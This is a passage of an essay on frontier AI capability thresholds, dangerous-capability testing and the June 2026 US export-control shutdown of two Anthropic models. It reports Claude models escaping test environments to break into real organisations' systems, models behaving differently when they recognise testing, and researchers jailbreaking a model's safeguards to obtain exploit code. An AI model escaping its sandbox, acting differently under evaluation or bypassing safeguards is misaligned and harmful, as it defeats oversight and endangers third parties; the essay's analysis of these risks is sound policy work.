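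The framework worked roughly as intended, since doubtful test results led to real protections on the day of release. But eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the range of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy already excluded the most sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and hardly at all from a few employees who might steal the weights. This argument is plausible, but the company still relaxed a requirement just before it had to meet it.

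### The 2026 judgments on Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic now treats its leading models as having CB-1 capabilities, so the dispute has moved to CB-2, a threshold the company rewrote in May 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz objected that the old wording covered any model that could significantly help people make a new weapon, while the new wording covers only a model that can replace scarce experts. The new threshold is harder to reach, and he rejected Anthropic's description of the change as a clarification.

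The change in wording mattered within two weeks, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June. Anthropic judged the model to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which would probably have put it over the threshold under the old wording.

The September judgment on Claude Opus 5.5 rested largely on a comparison with Mythos 5.1, released three weeks before. According to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 *System Card* (2026), the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Anthropic applied the same expanded biological safeguards as for its Fable models. Judging by comparison is quick and fairly sensible when models improve in small steps, but any error in the original judgment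 carries over to the new one.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on difficult scientific problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. On a problem involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2.

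No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and cited papers that had little to do with the problem. Anthropic took these failures of judgement as evidence that the model could not replace a leading specialist. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would predict a sudden jump in ability.

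### What the tests measure

Question sets are the cheapest tests to run. For the Virology Capabilities Test, which Jasper Götting and colleagues published in 2025, specialists wrote questions about practical laboratory problems that are hard to look up. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own areas, while OpenAI's o3 scored 44% on the whole test. A good score shows that the model has knowledge a weapons maker might need, but not that somebody without training could use it.

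Agent tasks give the model tools and a goal. For hacking, the usual format is capture the flag, in which the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on one such exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Practice systems are usually easier than real ones, because each has a known solution and nobody is watching for intruders.

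Some of the strongest evidence of hacking ability has come from tests that went wrong. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the real systems of three organisations. A rule based on demonstrated capability therefore requires companies to run tests that are themselves risky.

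Expert red-teamers can spot a fatal mistake in a plausible plan, which a question set would miss, but they may disagree about how serious the mistake is. Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely, because they measure how much better people do with the model than without it. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model, as in a drug trial.

The conclusions that can be drawn from an uplift trial depend on its task. The Opus 4 participants wrote plans, so their results don't show whether they could carry out the laboratory work.

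### The trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues (2026) tested the practical part in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks in a real laboratory, including growing cells, that together represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use AI models. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, and the analysts did not know who was in which group.

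The main measure was how many people completed the core tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), and chance could easily explain this difference. AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. The largest was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it.

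So few people finished that the main result provides little evidence about moderate effects. A rough 95% range for the difference in completion rates runs from 9 percentage points lower with AI to 6 points higher. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to about 13%, a trial of this size would usually not have detected the effect.

The researchers also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps. The results fit a modest benefit best, but they are compatible with a small harm or with a gain as large as the one in Anthropic's planning trial.

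There are several likely reasons why the laboratory results looked so much weaker than the question sets. A benchmark gives the model a complete, well-phrased question, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that something has gone wrong. Novices also have to recognise a good answer among bad ones, then carry it out with steady hands and clean equipment. One failed step can ruin the whole sequence. If a person had a 60% chance at each of five independent steps, the chance of completing all five would be:

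0.6^5 ≈ 0.08, or 8%

Raising the chance of success at each step to 70% would double the overall chance to 17%, so a tool that helps a little at every step could eventually matter a lot.

The trial suggests that companies should be careful about treating question scores as a measure of danger. It doesn't show that Anthropic was wrong to protect Opus 4, which also had to be safe against people more skilled than these novices. Its results came out in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session, and companies had released much stronger models by then. Between 1 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic alone released Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. A trial that takes a whole summer can't keep up with that pace, so a company usually has to base its decisions on faster, less realistic tests.

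### Scores near the threshold

Suppose a company considers a model dangerous if its true ability on some test is 60 points or more. Any single run of the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. One model's true ability is 63 and another's is 57, so only the first is dangerous. If the company treats a model as dangerous when it scores 60 or more on a single run, each model has a 27% chance of being misclassified.

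The company can protect itself by acting at 55 instead:

| Company acts at | Dangerous model passes | Harmless model sets off protections |
|---|---|---|
| 60 points | 27% | 27% |
| 55 points | 5% | 66% |

A lower threshold misses fewer dangerous models but raises more false alarms. Nuclear inspectors face the same tradeoff when they set the alarm threshold for missing plutonium. Running the capability test four times and averaging the scores would halve the random error and, with the threshold at 60 points, reduce both error rates to about 12%.

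Averaging doesn't help if every run scores too low for the same reason, such as poor elicitation by the testers. Suppose poor prompting lowers the dangerous model's score by 5 points each time, to an average of 58. Averaging four runs would then raise its chance of passing from 66% to 79% and make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

Anthropic's review of the first year of its policy (2026) lists tests that left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company considered the risk of badly underestimating its models to be low, and it began to track such gaps in its testing.

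Tests also become too easy. In June 2026 METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. It concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks, based partly on the trend from earlier models and on some information from Anthropic. MCNAIR's outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision found that the CB-2 judgment depended heavily on tests run with people, and that the newest automated test for it dated from May. When automated tests stop distinguishing between models, companies rely on slow trials and expert opinion. Anthropic acknowledged in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

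A correct test result can also become wrong later. The teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 reported problems with the software around it as well as with the model itself. If Anthropic or a customer fixes that software, people may get more from the same weights than the testers did. Some models also recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says companies should measure this effect.

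Thresholds for automated research can leave little room for error. One of Anthropic's conditions is that the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because AI is doing the research. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks the company should have treated the threshold as crossed. METR's estimate and the threshold measure somewhat different things, because since July Anthropic has counted only a doubling of the overall pace, and other causes could slow research down while AI speeds it up. But with an estimate this close to 2 and a range this wide, whether the threshold counts as crossed may depend more on its wording than on the evidence.

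### Safety margins and what they cost

Companies respond to such errors by acting before they are sure. Since late 2025, OpenAI has planned as though each new model could reach the High threshold in cybersecurity, according to Axios. That seems wise when a score can rise from 27% to 76% in three months. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra, though the evaluations were preliminary (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*).

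Google DeepMind builds a safety margin into its tests by setting an alert level below each threshold, low enough that a model should trigger the alert before a later version becomes dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert in 2025, although Google judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

Anthropic originally intended its tests to give warning at least a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Effective compute is compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024 because testers could not reliably predict what a model with six times the effective compute would be able to do. Later it began to apply some protections before a model reached the relevant threshold. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* observes that Mythos 5 got protections against CB-2 risks even though Anthropic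 placed it below CB-2. The essay proposes official warning levels between the two thresholds, based on how many of an attacker's difficulties a model removes. If these levels were published, outsiders would at least know which early sign had led to which protection.

Safety margins make models less useful to legitimate users. Biologists studying vaccines ask many of the same questions as someone planning an attack, so a cautious classifier blocks both. In August 2026, Anthropic cut the number of biology blocks on Claude Fable 5 by about 85% to reduce false positives, though it still barred dual-use work such as virology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Opus 5.5 came out the next month with a temporarily wide margin against cyber jailbreaks while Anthropic worked on reducing false alarms. A company that has to keep customers will notice the effects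 of false positives every day, but it can't observe a disaster that the margin prevented.

### Testing a model that already exists

A company can apply a capability threshold only once it has a model to test. By then a thief can steal the weights, and employees may already be using the model.

Testing during training gives an earlier warning. Anthropic's 2024 policy required full tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, or after six months of other improvements. But a snapshot of an unfinished model may be weaker than the final product, especially if the developer later adds reasoning training or better tools. A developer that finds a dangerous ability partway through training can pause the run, but it already has the weights of a model with that ability.

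Internal use is harder to cover. METR recorded its observations about an early version of Mythos 5.2 on 23 September 2026, 47 days before Anthropic released the model on 9 November. A company can use a model for its own research during such a gap, often with fewer restrictions than customers face. This matters most for sabotage by the model and for automated research, where the danger can arise entirely inside the company and blocking customers' questions does not reduce it.

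The frameworks have begun to cover internal deployment. The third version of Google's framework extends safety cases to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed. However, the 30 days start only when the company makes that determination, and staff can be using the model throughout. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment.

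### Who sets and marks the test

In most cases the developer writes the threshold, chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results. It also loses money if the results delay a release. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on a risk report, and GovAI points out that these reports still rely largely on the company's own account. This arrangement can go wrong without any dishonesty, because when the evidence is ambiguous, people tend to prefer the reading that lets them finish their work. There was a respectable argument for each of the rewordings in May 2025, May 2026 and July 2026.

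Outside auditors could check a company's decisions about its thresholds, and companies already use some outside testers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested that model before release. METR works without payment, which removes one reason to please the company. But for Opus 5.5, METR had remote access for only ten business days and used five tasks, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR states that it did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy, so its work was a useful second opinion on the model's abilities but much less than an audit of Anthropic's decision.

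Version 3.4 describes a review closer to an audit. Reviewers with no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal ties to its staff would receive a nearly complete version of the risk report. Within 30 days, they would publish their view of its reasoning, including any disagreements. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has to approve the reviewers and can demand a review at any time.

Without such a demand, a review is compulsory only if the public report leaves out important information and covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed it, so no review is required if the company wrongly concludes that the model is below the threshold, which is when an outside check would be most valuable. A separate yearly review looks only at whether Anthropic followed its procedures.

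Governments can also write their own tests, as the United States has done with a classified cyber benchmark, or they can leave the tests to companies and enforce the promises those companies make. California's SB 53 takes the second approach, but the developer chooses the thresholds in its safety plan and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

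## The June 2026 US restriction on two Anthropic models

In June 2026 the US government overruled Anthropic's judgment that its safeguards made Claude Fable 5, a powerful model, safe to sell. Anthropic launched the model on a Tuesday and switched it off worldwide that Friday in response to a letter from the Commerce Department. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, as the legal scholar Rozenshtein pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

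### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Before the US restriction, Anthropic imposed one on itself. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, because of its hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it.

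Anthropic gave the model to large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and the company was inviting about 150 more. Anthropic hoped to offer models this capable to everyone once it had strong enough safeguards.

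### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. Section 3 gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also required them to set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, makes the decision in consultation with White House and cybersecurity officials.

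In the same 60 days, the agencies had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get the model early, so the public may wait longer than 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to a commentary quoted in the LessWrong post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*.

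The order also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argued that the president could not lawfully have created such a requirement without an existing or new statute. The clause means only that section 3 gives officials no power to require licences. It does not stop them from using powers that Congress granted elsewhere, and the Commerce Department used such powers ten days later.

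### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Like their 5.2 successors, they were one underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could use Fable, but when its classifiers detected a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos and gave it only to Glasswing partners. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable without finding a universal jailbreak, which is one that unblocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one, however, and Anthropic said at the launch that it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

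Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The US government learned of their report.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. The restrictions covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, but not permanent residents. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report, notes that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check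 its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

| From | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing partners | Anyone |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | More than 100 approved US institutions | No customers |
| 1 July | Approved US organisations, with wider access under discussion | Anyone |

The 26 June row reflects a second letter from Lutnick, which dropped the licence requirement for a list of trusted organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included major companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

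Although Mythos had fewer safeguards, it became available again before Fable. This was consistent with the government's concern, because officials knew who the Mythos users were, while Fable was open to people they didn't know and relied on the disputed safeguards.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing a new evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. The licence requirement was gone, but Anthropic was still coordinating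 with officials over which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5.

### Whether using a model is exporting it

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. Commerce had often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

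*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. The 2018 export control law allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking ability gave the second ground some factual basis. But a risk involving certain countries' military intelligence services does not readily explain why a Canadian office worker would need a licence.

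Either ground would hold only if export law covered the models and letting people use them counted as exporting them. Both conditions were doubtful.

Export law covers "technology", which roughly means information needed to develop, produce or use another item. The January 2025 rule listed model weights under entry 4E091, but BIS never enforced it. Lutnick's letter applied to the models themselves and did not identify any item they were needed to develop, produce or use.

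Sending the weights abroad would clearly be an export, and giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a "deemed export". But someone who uses Fable over the internet receives only its answers, not the weights or the code.

In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated this kind of service, remote use of cloud software, as outside export controls if the provider transferred no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026, and companies had relied on them for years. BIS had also explained in 2016 that the mere possibility of access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS lacked this power.

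Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how Commerce might reply. Commerce's best argument is probably distillation, since a foreign company that trained its own model on Fable's answers might gain much of what the weights would give it. The essay responds that a skilled person can partly reconstruct ordinary software's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. This is a good legal point, although distillation may now be easier and more valuable than reconstructing source code. The comparison also doesn't support a ban on every foreign user, since most don't ask nearly enough questions to train a model.

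Rozenshtein suggests another theory, in which the model's answers would be the controlled technology. If Fable wrote instructions needed to use controlled hacking software, sending those instructions abroad could be an export. This would fit the danger much better than treating all access as an export. It would also be a narrower control, because most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify blocking all answers, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest. The *Harvard Law Review* essay adds that the letter did not mention individual answers, and that answers the model has not yet written are only potential technology.

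Later, in November, BIS also restricted foreign companies' remote use of advanced chips, but it used a published rule with a numerical limit.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). Its main claim was that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the export control law (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026). Legion also argued that Fable 5 counted as "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions to protect the free exchange of ideas.

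The company dropped the case after access returned, according to its law firm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. As in Daniel Bernstein's case over encryption code, the government changed its policy before the courts settled the larger question. Commerce could therefore send another company a similar letter and make the same legal argument.

### The evidence of danger

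The two factual disputes in June were about how good the underlying model was at hacking and how much of that ability the Amazon technique made available to the public.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) is the most useful outside evidence on the underlying model. Published on 11 June, the day before Lutnick's letter, it collected the public evidence on Mythos Preview. It found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. Glasswing partners reported finding far more flaws, but they were also spending far more on the search, and an older model might have found many of them with similar funding. Mythos 5, the version at issue in June, improved only modestly on the preview in cyber benchmarks.

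Some rivals had similar abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* judged Anthropic's model a step up from earlier ones. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did slightly better on the institute's expert-level tasks, as Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports:

| Model | Average pass rate on expert-level cyber tasks |
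|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

GPT-5.5 was also the second model, after Mythos, to complete a simulated attack on a company network, though the network had no active defences, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, the security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that anyone could already use GPT-5.5. However, Epoch AI found Mythos Preview well ahead of GPT-5.5 at writing exploits, so whether the two were equals depends on which hacking skill a test measures.

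The government's account of the second dispute comes mainly from David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, whom Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown a way to get a working "cyber weapon" out of Fable, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By this account, the government used export controls as a last resort against a company that put a consumer product ahead of safety.

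Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws the company had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material, and many less capable ones found the same flaws, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7. All eight models it named could produce the same exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest models.

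If Anthropic's tests are right, the reported results gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the claim is specific enough for others to check. It doesn't fully settle the matter, because someone more patient or more skilled might have used the same technique to get something worse than what was demonstrated. That would be a fair reason to investigate urgently, and perhaps to pause the model for a few days during the investigation.

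The government has not published any evidence that the technique went further. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If the researchers thought this of the old safeguards, the case for taking Fable offline looks weak, unless officials had information they did not release.

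Critics also questioned the motive. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and the company was fighting that label in court. Pete Hegseth, who runs the department, publicly celebrated the June order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the order arbitrary and said this history made it hard to tell safety concerns from hostility. On 18 June four members of Congress asked Commerce for its technical evaluations and criteria (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). They also asked whether it had tested every model against the same standard and followed the consultation process the law requires for controls on emerging technology.

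### Capability as the trigger, access as the controlled item

A demonstrated capability of Fable as a product, including its safeguards, triggered the controls. Regulating by weights or by compute could not have distinguished Fable from Mythos, since the two share the same underlying model and therefore the same training. The new classifier did not change that model's hacking ability, yet the government was willing to lift the controls once the classifier was in place. A trigger based on what users can do tracks danger more closely here than a FLOP count would, but whether a product meets it can change overnight, when somebody finds a new jailbreak or a developer adds a filter.

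Every current safeguard probably has some narrow weakness, so a rule that withdrew a model after any jailbreak would, as Anthropic argued, stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much ability they add beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, and how easy they are to use and to find. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A government could use a scale like this to decide when to restrict a model, though someone other than the developer would need to do the scoring.

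The order restricted access to two named models, which made it easy to understand. Restricting access was also very fast, because Anthropic ran the models on computers that it or its partners controlled. Nobody could have withdrawn an open-weight model in an evening. The order was also reversible, so if it was a mistake, it lasted less than three weeks.

But because the order restricted models by name, other companies couldn't learn from it what they must avoid. GPT-5.5, which had similar scores, stayed on sale, and restricting an equally capable model under another name would have required a new letter. Nationality was also a poor guide to who might misuse the models. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, American criminals could have kept using Fable while its foreign safety researchers could not. In practice the order cut off everyone, including the defenders who were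 using Mythos to repair software. Axios reports that the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that progress in open models undermines all such limits on access. In July, the UK institute estimated that open models lag by four to seven months, so such limits can at best delay access to similar capabilities.

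### A secret threshold

The NSA's threshold did not exist when Lutnick acted, since the agencies had until 1 August to create it. It could make later decisions less arbitrary by giving officials a fixed standard to compare models against, but outsiders cannot check whether officials follow it.

Secrecy makes planning difficult for developers. They can calculate training compute in advance, but not a classified score on a classified test, so they have to ask the government about each model. A large company that submits several models may work out roughly where the threshold lies, but a newcomer has no such experience. According to the commentary on LessWrong, most employees of AI companies have no security clearance, so they may not know the rules that apply to their own work.

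The government has good reasons to keep some of this secret. Developers could train a model to do well or badly on published test questions, and realistic hacking tasks might expose weaknesses in US systems or reveal NSA methods. But these reasons apply mostly to the questions. The government could describe the abilities that make a model "covered" without releasing the tasks, just as examination boards publish the syllabus and the pass criteria but keep the questions secret until the day of the test. AI companies describe their own thresholds in much the same way.

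The order also concentrates authority in the NSA, which helps build the benchmark and whose director determines when a model is covered. The NSA also breaks into foreign computer networks, so it has its own uses for early access to a model that finds software flaws. The order requires consultation with other officials but no outside review. In a critique of the order, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". That objection applies to a government's secret determination about a model as well as to a company's assurances.

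### The unpublished framework

An official said in early August that the voluntary framework was complete (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Wang (2026) adds in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the testing metrics were also undisclosed.

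CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the document was still secret in September. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found that it remained unpublished on 13 October and listed basic facts the public did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

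Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued on 26 June that the order had created a system of compulsory approval. That day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step, and Axios reports that the company considered such reviews unsustainable. No licence requirement applied to OpenAI, but the government had just forced a competitor's models offline. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the August framework "voluntary" in name only.

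The order contains no penalty for refusing to take part. But a company that refuses must consider whether Commerce might send it a letter like the one Anthropic received, so the June episode probably creates much of the pressure to join the framework. This arrangement is hard to challenge in court because a company that agrees to a request has no order to contest.

Anthropic has accepted government involvement in principle. Shortly before the June letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. After the controls ended, Anthropic repeated that the rules should be transparent and apply equally to all leading developers. It has also continued to vet users itself, and in October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which gives qualified security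 professionals three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocks on their work.

In July two members of the House, one from each party, prepared the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would explicitly authorize the Department of Homeland Security to order leading companies to slow or shut down models it considered too dangerous, according to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). It would also require the companies to report incidents and build the technical means to comply. A statute would remove the argument over whether using a model is an export, but the department would still need a way to decide which models are too dangerous.
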